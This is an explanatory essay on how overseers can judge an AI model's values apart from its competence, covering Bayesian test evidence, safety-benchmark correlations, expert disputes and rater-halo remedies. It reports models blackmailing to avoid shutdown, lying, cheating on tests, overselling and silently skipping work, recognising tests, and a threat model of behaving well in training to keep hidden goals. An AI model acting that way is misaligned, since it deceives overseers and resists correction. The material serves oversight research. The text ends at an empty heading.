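Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. If *G* means that a model has good values, *B* that it has bad ones, and *E* is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The odds that an AI system has good values, given some evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the values are good divided by its probability if they are bad. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

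Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a weak model's values are good. The model will behave well throughout the tests with probability 0.9 if its values are good, because even a well-meaning model can make mistakes, and with probability 0.3 if they are bad. If it does behave well, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the auditor should now be 75 per cent confident that its values are good.

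Suppose a much stronger model passes the same tests. If it has good values, it rarely blunders, so it passes with probability 0.99. If it has bad values, it can usually work out what the testers want to see, and passes with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so the auditor's confidence should rise from 50 to 52 per cent.

Ability makes both good and bad models more likely to pass, but the good weak model already passed 90 per cent of the time, so it had much less room to improve than the bad one. The result therefore depends on the assumption that ability raises the bad model's pass rate from 30 to 90 per cent. If a strong model with bad values still passed only 30 per cent of the time, a strong model's clean record would justify 77 per cent confidence in its values, slightly more than a weak model's. The strong model's record is weaker evidence of good values only if a bad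 strong model passes more than 33 per cent of the time.

Whether ability helps a model with bad values pass checks depends on what is wrong with those values. A model with an aim that its developers would remove if they found it has a reason to hide that aim, and ability helps it do so. A model that has picked up a habit of leaving out bad news isn't trying to pass, so ability may not help it much. If half of the capable models with bad values were of each kind, and passed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, a clean record would justify about 62 per cent confidence that a capable model has good values.

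Running more tests helps if the results are independent. The auditor would need 12 independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each to gain as much confidence as one test with a ratio of 3 provides. But a model that can detect one test can probably detect similar ones, so the twelfth pass may add almost no evidence to the first.

A failure, however, is stronger evidence of bad values when it comes from the strong model. That model fails with probability 0.01 if its values are good and 0.1 if they are bad, so a failure should cut the auditor's confidence in its values to 9 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the weak model. An auditor is therefore wrong to excuse a strong model's one lapse because the rest of its record is so good.

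This standard is stricter than the measure of inflation used so far, which is the rise in a rating when only apparent competence changes. An auditor who is 75 per cent confident in both models shows no inflation by that measure, but by this standard is 23 points too confident in the strong one. The standard can also justify a higher rating for the strong model. If three-quarters of strong models have good values, the auditor should start with odds of 3 to 1, and a clean record then raises confidence to 77 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from what the auditor already knew about strong models in general, so the higher rating depends heavily on whether capable models do tend to have better values.

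### The case for expecting better values from more capable models

There is a good case that competence and good values go together, partly because nobody can follow an instruction without understanding it. A coding agent that doesn't realise a customer must never receive the same refund twice can't do what the company intends, however good its aims. Alignment covers conduct as well as values, so competence is part of it.

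*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examined how well 14 models identified the task they were supposed to do, and how much of the variation between them was explained by their ability to carry out such tasks. Capability explained 43 per cent of the variation on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. But on a shopping task that all the models could perform, they still differed widely in how well they identified what to do, and models that did this well on one kind of task tended to do it well on the others. Something besides capability therefore affected the results, but it need not have been good intentions, since the test measured how well models found out what a user wanted, not whether they cared about it.

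Some philosophers would go further and argue that if moral truths can be discovered, a more intelligent agent should discover more of them. On one view, anyone who recognises a moral reason is thereby moved to act on it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that consistency alone requires an agent to respect the rights of others. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that reasoning about how the world is never yields a goal by itself. Armstrong asks how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The debate is unresolved, and an overseer judging a particular model is better off looking at how such models behave.

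Myers and Everett worry about inferring morality from intelligence, but they grant the optimists that, among the systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this correlation largely to deliberate safety work: training on human ratings, training on written principles, and extensive testing by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Capable models that have not had this training, or that have been retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same agreement. People who infer morality from intelligence may therefore be roughly right at present, but for the wrong reason, and they would go wrong if competition led companies to spend less on safety or if more developers released models without this safety work.

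Suppose 80 per cent of strong models and 40 per cent of weak ones have had thorough safety training, and that this training gives 90 per cent of models good values, compared with 30 per cent of models without it. Then 78 per cent of strong models and 54 per cent of weak ones have good values. An overseer who knows nothing else about a model is right to count its strength in its favour. But an overseer who already knows whether the model had the training learns nothing more from its strength, because strong and weak models with the same training history are equally likely to have good values.

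Recent history fits this account. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike recalls that the first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, were more capable but behaved worse in several ways. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on software tests. Most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then made training material to counter blackmail, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also says it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever.

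Myers and Everett's answer may still understate what capability contributes. Training on written principles presumably works better on a model that understands them, so the same safety work could achieve more with a stronger model. In the example, the figure for strong models with the training would then be above 90 per cent, and a model's strength would be evidence of good values even to an overseer who knew how the developer had trained it.

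### Safety scores that rise with capability

If more capable models score better on safety tests, they may be safer, or the tests may reward capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates which tests might reward capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first put each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning on a common scale, then added them into a single capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models they studied, this score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings matched. In the table, 1 means that the more capable of any two models always scored as safer, and −1 means that it always scored as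 less safe.

| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
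| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlated more strongly with capability than a typical capability test did.

The results in the table split roughly between knowing what is right and doing it, or between moral competence and moral motivation. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved worse in the games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without checking, because scores on a test of conduct could also turn out to correlate with capability.

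The conclusion that the tests most correlated with capability mostly measure capability needs an argument as well as the correlation. If capable models really did have better values, a perfect test of values would show the same high correlation. The argument is easy for TruthfulQA, since a model has to know the facts to avoid a misconception. It is less obvious for Chatbot Arena, where users might prefer an answer because it is more competent, more considerate or only more agreeable. The negative correlations may also reflect ability rather than worse values. To flatter a user, a model has to notice what they would like to hear, so the weakest models may have seemed candid because they failed to notice. Some of the models had only half a billion parameters, and a pattern across such a wide range may not hold among today's leading systems.

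### Honesty under pressure

A test of honesty has to measure a model's beliefs to show whether the model is lying. TruthfulQA doesn't measure beliefs, so a model with more knowledge will look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does measure them, using 1,500 examples that people wrote and checked.

Each example concerns a factual claim, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 per cent in 2020. The testers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. They treat the answers as the model's belief if they are consistent. In a separate conversation, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. An LLM judge extracts the claim from each answer. A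 model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, so it can be honest but wrong.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on accuracy (a correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

However, the honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, and a model can avoid lying by dodging the question or by having no consistent belief to contradict. Small models often have no consistent belief. The last column of the table shows how much difference this makes. It is calculated from the two columns before it and leaves out the examples in which the model was evasive or had no belief.

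| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Honest, as a share of honest and lying answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 18% |
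| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 64% |

The tiny Llama model gets a better honesty score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (87 against 73), although Claude gave honest answers more than three times as often. To address this problem, Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the examples in which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation between honesty and computation became weaker. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, the correlation disappeared. We can safely conclude that greater scale did not make these models more honest, but the evidence that it made them less honest is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

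The lies that MASK counts include some that the user asked for. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, between 15 and 25 per cent of the pressure prompts in most categories explicitly request a position that contradicts the model's belief, as do about half of those that request disinformation. A model that complies is obeying its user while helping to deceive somebody else. This is a different failure of honesty from deceiving the user, and a better grasp of instructions could make it more common. MASK also covers only false statements, so the coding agent's refund report, in which every sentence was true, would pass.

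Ren and colleagues found that models with a stronger preference for honest outcomes lied less. They inferred the strength of each model's preference from its choices between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. So the differences in lying reflect, at least in part, something more like values than ability.

### Results from newer models

Some models have since broken this pattern. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a one-person project from 2026, reports that computation still predicts accuracy across seven newer models, and that most of them are no more honest than the old trend would suggest. Two are among the most accurate and are also far more honest than the trend predicts. The preview doesn't name them, and outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into a commercial model.

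Scale Labs scores models on 500 examples that it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Honesty scores range from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning mode on, scored 95 and the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 88, while two other models from the first half of 2025, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of DeepSeek V3, scored 56 and 45. All of these were capable systems, so an overseer who knew only that a model was capable could have inferred little about how often it lied under pressure.

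The evidence on other kinds of misconduct is equally unsettled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their conduct. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44, from 21 models). When the researchers added 19 more models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16 across all 40, and it was 0.07 among the new ones alone. The samples are too small to establish that the relation changed, or that there was one to begin with. Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, that disappeared in a sample of 18.

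Knowing who developed a model was more informative. After Wang and colleagues controlled for models' knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks. It also accounted for more than half of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. The study included only a few models from each developer, and developers differ in many ways besides their safety work. Still, we would expect this result if Myers and Everett are right about where good behaviour comes from.

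The study's safety scores can also mislead readers who don't know how the test is scored. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable of the 18 models, got the top score. When asked to review records of agents at work, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless ones as harmless. Its high safety score may partly reflect an inability to complete the harmful tasks.

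Capability and safety training can together make one part of alignment worse. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) measured how much less faithfully models carried out tasks whose content they opposed. The gap was 7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 26 points for the 70-billion version, and 32 points, the widest, for a Claude Sonnet model. The paper attributes this to larger models holding firmer beliefs, noticing conflicts with them more reliably, and having had more training to suppress claims they oppose. A user may well prefer a model that won't write propaganda, but a model that quietly alters the work instead of refusing it has failed to disclose something that matters, and the more capable models in this study did so more.

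### How well aligned are current models?

Alignment researchers disagree about how to read the evidence, including how much weight to give good behaviour in tests. Leike, one of the optimists, writes that Anthropic's main measure of alignment is automated auditing. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another grades the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, Opus 4.5 (November) was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Models also became more capable over the same months.

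Leike thinks that the models' learning to recognise the tests had some effect, but a small one compared with the improvement. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and better behaved. This is useful evidence against the worst case, in which models behave better only because they are better at spotting tests. It doesn't fix the measure itself, which Leike calls very imperfect. An AI grader can be fooled by appearances, as happened with the LLM judges that rewarded an untrue apology.

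Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, agrees about the present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he writes that most current models are "pretty well aligned", and that he would probably prefer the considered values of Claude 3 Opus to those of a median human. He worries that researchers have met only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong. The misbehaving models found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and treated invented scenarios as real.

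He expects both of those advantages to fade. Models are already getting better at telling when they are being tested, and a more able model can play its part more convincingly. He also argues that training selects the most successful of the many characters a language model can imitate. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a brilliant schemer, so training selects clumsier characters, such as the melodramatic blackmailer of science fiction. A stronger model could play the schemer well enough for training to select that character instead.

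He worries most about training on long projects in the real world, such as running a business. This training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and a model with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent. He still considers it the most serious danger, because developers have so far done little training of this kind.

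In terms of Bayes' rule, Hubinger is arguing that the probability of a bad model passing will rise from something like 0.3 towards 0.9. Anthropic's test results can't refute that, because they show how often models pass but not how often a bad one would. Researchers can estimate that rate by building "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately misaligned in what Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes as toy environments. Because the researchers know these models have bad values, they can count how often such models pass. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that flaws introduced on purpose resemble those that arise unnoticed.

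Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their reputations as optimist and worrier suggest. Like Hubinger, Leike thinks that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem, and he reports little progress on tasks with no clear right answer. He is more hopeful because he thinks people only need to build a model that they can still check and that is as good as they are at alignment research. That model could then work on the harder problem. Hubinger supports the plan too, but points out that the research model would have to be trustworthy, and that the hard problems may arrive before it does. A reader commented on Leike's essay that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, and so would be poor at catching them.

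Ryan Greenblatt disputes what the other two agree on. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that the agents he works with, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheat without making it clear. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These tended to be the tricky parts, where a failure would be hard to spot. If he asked whether it had done everything, it immediately admitted that it hadn't.

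This is the same behavior as in the refund report. Greenblatt suspects that training causes it, because graders who can't check difficult work reward whatever looks finished. He doesn't think the agents are plotting anything, and he says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. But he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

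His most important observation for overseers is that agents seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard. He often had a second AI review the first one's work. These reviews could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. Some reviewers were fooled even after he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

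This is one expert's experience, without a controlled comparison. Greenblatt notes that he gives agents unusually hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, so an engineer who works closely with an agent on ordinary software would see much less of this. Others have told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversells less. In many of his examples, he can't be sure whether the agent was unwilling or unable to do better. For tasks like his own, he put the chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70 per cent, and the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45 per cent. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

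Much of what the three report could be true at once. Leike's figures come from misconduct that a grader can recognise, such as blackmail, and developers can train a model out of anything they can recognise. Greenblatt describes work whose faults nobody notices until later. An agent that reports failures honestly when a test suite would expose them, and glosses over them when nothing would, will build up an excellent record on checkable tasks. That record is weak evidence of whether the agent is honest, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest agent would have earned it too.

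### Better values and greater harm

Even an overseer who has good grounds to trust a model's values has answered only one of two questions. In its 2026 documents on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model both as its best-aligned to that date and as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. That sounds contradictory, but risk depends on how much damage misconduct would do as well as on how likely it is:

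$$\text{expected harm per task} = \text{probability of misconduct} \times \text{average damage}$$

Suppose an older agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and does £1,000 of damage each time, so the expected harm is £1 per task. A newer agent misbehaves in only one task in 5,000. But because it is more able, the company lets it issue refunds without approval and change the payment system, so each lapse does £20,000 of damage. Its expected harm is £4 per task, four times the older agent's, even though it misbehaves a fifth as often.

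An overseer can also know the possible damage better than the rate of misconduct. The company can work out the possible damage from what the agent has access to, whatever its values are. It has to estimate the rate from the agent's record, and that kind of evidence may weaken as agents become more capable. If the true rate for the newer agent were one in 1,000, because tests had missed four lapses out of five, the expected harm would be £20 per task. With the same mistake about the older agent, it would be £5.

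A single score for safety or trust doesn't distinguish a model's competence from its values. An official who hears only that a model is the best-aligned yet may relax the limits on what it can do, and one who hears only that it is the riskiest may assume that its values have got worse. People can judge competence and values separately when asked about each, as some readers of the OmegaAI stories did.

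## Rating procedures that keep competence and honesty apart

An engineer who gives an agent's report a single overall mark can't tell afterwards how much of the mark came from the clear prose. The simplest remedy is a form with separate scales for ability, accuracy and honesty. The engineer then has to rate each one, but may still base all three ratings on the same impression.

Researchers have used separate scales for moral judgments of machines, but in Ullman and Malle's study of robots, ratings on every scale still changed when participants learned about reliability. The main studies of other remedies asked people to rate employees, essays or factual answers, so their results apply only by analogy to judgments of an AI system's honesty or values.

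### What separate scales achieve

Halo in ratings is typically a problem when one rater gives several scores to the same person, as Eckes and Jin (2022) explain, citing the psychologist William Cooper's 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo* among others. Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance distinguished three ways it can arise. A general impression of the agent can affect every score, in which case it helps to hide the polish of the agent's report from the rater. One striking quality, such as ability, can affect the other scores, so a different person should rate that quality. Or the rater may not see the difference between two criteria, such as accuracy and honesty, and needs clearer definitions.

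Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies to estimate the size of the halo effect. Halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33 per cent in supervisors' ratings and by 63 per cent in colleagues' ratings. If two qualities really correlated at .45, they would correlate at about .60 in supervisors' ratings and about .73 in colleagues'.

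A single general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the variation after the researchers allowed for halo and three other sources of error. People who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the rest. Ability and honesty may also be related in the models that overseers judge, so overseers shouldn't try to make their ratings of the two unrelated.

Raters also tend to miss changes in how closely qualities are actually related. In an experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched and rated sets of videotapes in which the real relation between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between their ratings. If a new generation of models became more capable but no more honest, overseers might still rate it higher on both.

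### Merged criteria in ratings of chatbots

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics from their own team evaluate answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. In the first round, they scored answers to ten questions about real events on named criteria such as correctness, depth and bias. In the second, they evaluated answers about seven everyday problems, using a form that asked plain questions instead of naming the criteria. In the third, they looked for errors in answers to six trick questions, such as one about a UNESCO charter that didn't exist.

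The evaluators often confused the criteria. They marked correctness as if it meant depth or being up to date, and relevance as if it meant consistency. They also rewarded long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were poor. When Gemini correctly said that the UNESCO charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, none of the three evaluators reported a problem.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the tasks, the forms and the number of questions all changed together, so density may not have been the cause. The team also made a mistake when pasting the references into the first round's materials, so the evaluators may have paid more attention to references in the second round because they now had usable ones. Because the study had only three evaluators, it is best read as an example of how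 separate scales can fail among educated people who are trying to use them properly. It covered correctness, credibility and similar qualities of answers, but not whether the chatbots were honest.

### Training raters

Some training warns raters against common errors, including halo. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested this training on people who rated videotaped performances in two jobs. It reduced halo, more in one job than in the other, but didn't make the ratings more accurate. No rating format was consistently best.

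A rater can reduce halo without learning anything more about the person or system being rated. Suppose an engineer gives an agent 6 out of 7 for both ability and honesty, then remembers the training and lowers honesty to 4 without opening the test log. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only .05 between accuracy and measures of rating errors such as halo. A company that judged its training by how far apart its raters' scores were would learn little about whether their ratings were accurate.

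Frame-of-reference training has a better record. *Beyond rating accuracy* explains that it gives raters a standard for each quality, so that they all mean the same thing by it. *Rater training revisited*, a meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), found that this training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others.

For an agent's honesty, the standard could assign 7 to a report that discloses every important failure the agent had processed, 4 to one that mentions them but plays them down, and 1 to one that hides a failure that would change the reader's decision. Raters could then practise on old reports that an expert has already rated after studying the logs, comparing their rating with the expert's after each one. This addresses confusion between criteria. Its main drawback is the work of writing the standards and doing the expert ratings.

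Agreement between trained raters doesn't prove that the training worked. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study in ten nursing homes where independent raters used scales tied to specific behaviour. Their ratings agreed significantly but still showed halo and leniency. If every engineer on a team gives higher honesty scores to well-written answers, their scores will agree because they share that bias.

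### One rater for each quality

A stricter arrangement has one person rate ability and another rate honesty, so that a high score for ability can't influence the score for honesty. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) tested this arrangement on 2,000 pieces of school writing. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one quality: the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling. A fifth group scored all four.

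When different raters scored each of the four qualities, the correlations between qualities ranged from .42 to .63, averaging .54. When the same raters scored all four, the correlations ranged from .55 to .75, averaging .67. Two raters who scored a single quality also agreed with each other more closely than two who scored all four. Some of the difference in correlations may come from leniency rather than halo, because a generous rater who scores all four qualities will raise every mark.

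Separate raters reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the statistical analysis, their scores still shared something besides the qualities themselves, which Lai and colleagues call puzzling. A likely reason is that someone who scores only organisation can still see the spelling. Similarly, an engineer who rates only honesty but reads the whole report will still notice how well it explains the fault. Separate raters work best if each also sees different material. They also take more work, since four people read each essay instead of one.

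Another version needs only one rater but changes the order of work. The engineer scores the honesty of all twenty reports in a batch, then their accuracy, so no report gets both scores at once. The evidence for this is thin and comes partly from consumer surveys. Lüttin's master's thesis, *Halo Effects in Consumer Surveys* (2012), lists two toothpaste studies from the 1970s in which mixing up the brands reduced halo. A third study, of shops, also varied the mixing, but Lüttin attributes its reduction in halo to other factors.

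The thesis also cites a study in which customers showed less halo if they rated a service straight after using it, so it makes sense for an engineer to score honesty while the log is still open. The order of the criteria on the form also affects halo, according to Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, which the nursing review cites. Putting honesty before ability seems sensible, though nobody has established that this order is best for rating AI systems.

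### Hiding the model's name and evening out its style

Blinding means hiding from raters which model they are judging and how it scored on benchmarks. It blocks inferences from reputation, like those Myers and Everett's participants made from OmegaAI's reported intelligence. What the model writes can still impress raters, as it did Oliveira and colleagues' blind evaluators, and experienced raters may recognise a model from its style.

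Blinding also hides useful evidence. If a developer has given one model thorough safety training and another none, an auditor should take that into account. To do so, the auditor can record a blind rating, then learn the model's identity and give a written reason for any change. Others could then question a reason such as "this model tops the coding benchmarks".

Rewriting all the answers in the same plain style before they are rated can reduce the influence of style on the ratings. The comparison of GPT-4 with the columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that matching styles can matter, because the result was nearly a tie once GPT-4 had imitated his writing. A uniform format should also reduce bias in LLM judges, several of which favour answers with headings and bold type.

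Rewriting can change the content. If the agent wrote "I think the refund code now works" and this becomes "The refund code now works", the agent will look less honest than it was. Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot had the opposite problem, because the rewrites were so awkward that they may have suggested doubt. A second person therefore has to check that every claim, figure and expression of uncertainty is still there. Even a perfect rewrite can't reveal a failed test that the original report left out.

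### Adjusting for style afterwards

If there are too many answers to rewrite, a statistician can estimate how much style affected people's choices and subtract it. Chatbot Arena introduced such an adjustment to its public ranking in 2024. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, but each score now belongs to a model rather than to a single answer. In a simplified version that adjusts only for length,

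$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \gamma s), \qquad s = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the models' scores, *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of their answers, and *γ* is the effect of length on votes. The regression finds the scores and the value of *γ* that make the actual votes as probable as possible. It can separate the two because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer, *γ* will be positive.

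Suppose model A writes 600 words to model B's 200, so that *s* is 0.5, and A wins 65 per cent of the votes. That corresponds to a lead of 0.62 inside the brackets. If *γ* is 1, length accounts for 0.5 of the lead, leaving 0.12. The formula then predicts that A would win about 53 per cent of the votes if the answers were equally long.

The actual adjustment also covers the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose.

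The adjustment can remove too much, because length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. A refund report that lists all 200 tests is longer than one that hides the failure, and the regression would attribute some of its advantage to style. Industrial psychologists had a similar dispute over a proposal to remove halo by subtracting each worker's overall rating from the specific ones. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argued that this inevitably also removes some real differences between workers.

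The two reports in the worked example on training show how an adjustment could help but also overshoot. Raters influenced by the halo preferred the honest report, B, only 27 per cent of the time. If a developer could measure polish and subtract its whole effect, B would win 82 per cent of comparisons. Raters who judged honesty correctly would have chosen B 62 per cent of the time, because they would still have had a legitimate preference for clear writing, which the adjustment removes along with the halo. In practice, nobody has a simple count of polish as they do of words and headings. Users' votes also record which answer they preferred, so an adjusted ranking is still not a ranking of honesty.

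### Committing to an answer first

Other procedures are meant to make overseers think before they accept a system's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with what they called cognitive forcing. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. With cognitive forcing, some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

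Taken together, these measures reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations alone, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The experiment measured whether people accepted wrong advice about food, so it is evidence about accuracy only.

An engineer can't rewrite the refund code before every review, but could spend a few minutes reading the test log and listing what an honest report should mention, then compare the agent's report with that list. This would help against persuasive explanations and reduced checking, and particularly against omissions. A button for checking the evidence, like the one Liao and Sundar tested, helps only if someone clicks it. Paying people for accuracy in the film experiments made them somewhat more careful but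 gave them no new way to detect omissions.

### Planted errors

Overseers rarely learn what they have missed, but a company can estimate how many misleading reports get through by planting some of its own. Suppose it plants 20 among the real reports, and its engineers catch 12 of those and 9 unplanted ones. If the unplanted ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the engineers catch about 60 per cent of both, so there were probably about 15 unplanted ones and 6 got through. With only 20 planted reports, the detection rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent, which would put the total number of unplanted ones between 12 and 23.

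Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command was similar, but it measured only whether people rejected the command, not what they thought of the agent.

The same method could measure inflation directly. The company would plant the same omission in a polished report and a clumsy one, then give each version to different engineers. If they caught 18 of 20 omissions in clumsy reports and 12 of 20 in polished ones, polish would have lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The engineers could also rate each agent's honesty, which would show whether polish improves their opinion of an agent that has hidden something.

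Planted errors take time to write, and an engineer may waste an afternoon on one. The company also has to remove them before anyone acts on them or uses the ratings for training. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the engineers will look more vigilant than they are.

### Warnings and AI literacy

Warning raters that an answer might contain inaccurate information takes little effort. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning on 419 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 18 answers by GPT-3.5 from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were correct, a third contained a subtle invention and a third contained a blatant one. For example, when asked what colour the sun appears from space, the model might answer white, pale violet or neon green. Half of the participants saw the warning with each answer.

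| Answers | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning left people's ratings of correct answers almost unchanged, so it made them more discerning rather than more suspicious of everything. But the effect was small, and people still rated the subtle inventions above the middle of the scale. The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had no effect on trust. Nahar and colleagues' participants may have been more receptive because they were rating accuracy for about a quarter of an hour and two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Someone who sees the same warning every day above mostly correct answers would have good reason to ignore it. The warning was about false statements, so it wouldn't have helped with the refund report.

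AI literacy training goes further by teaching people how these systems work and where they fail. The physicians in Pakistan had taken such a course and still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Some critics think such training addresses the wrong problem. 4TU. Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026) recalls the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. She had seen him develop it over several months and knew it was just software, but she soon sent him out so she could talk to it in private. The essay argues that knowledge is necessary but doesn't protect people, because the problem often lies in what they want. It is about emotional attachment to chatbots, but an engineer with a deadline also has a reason to want the agent's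 report to be complete. Giving the review to someone who doesn't share the deadline would then help more than sending the engineer on another course.

### A protocol for the refund report

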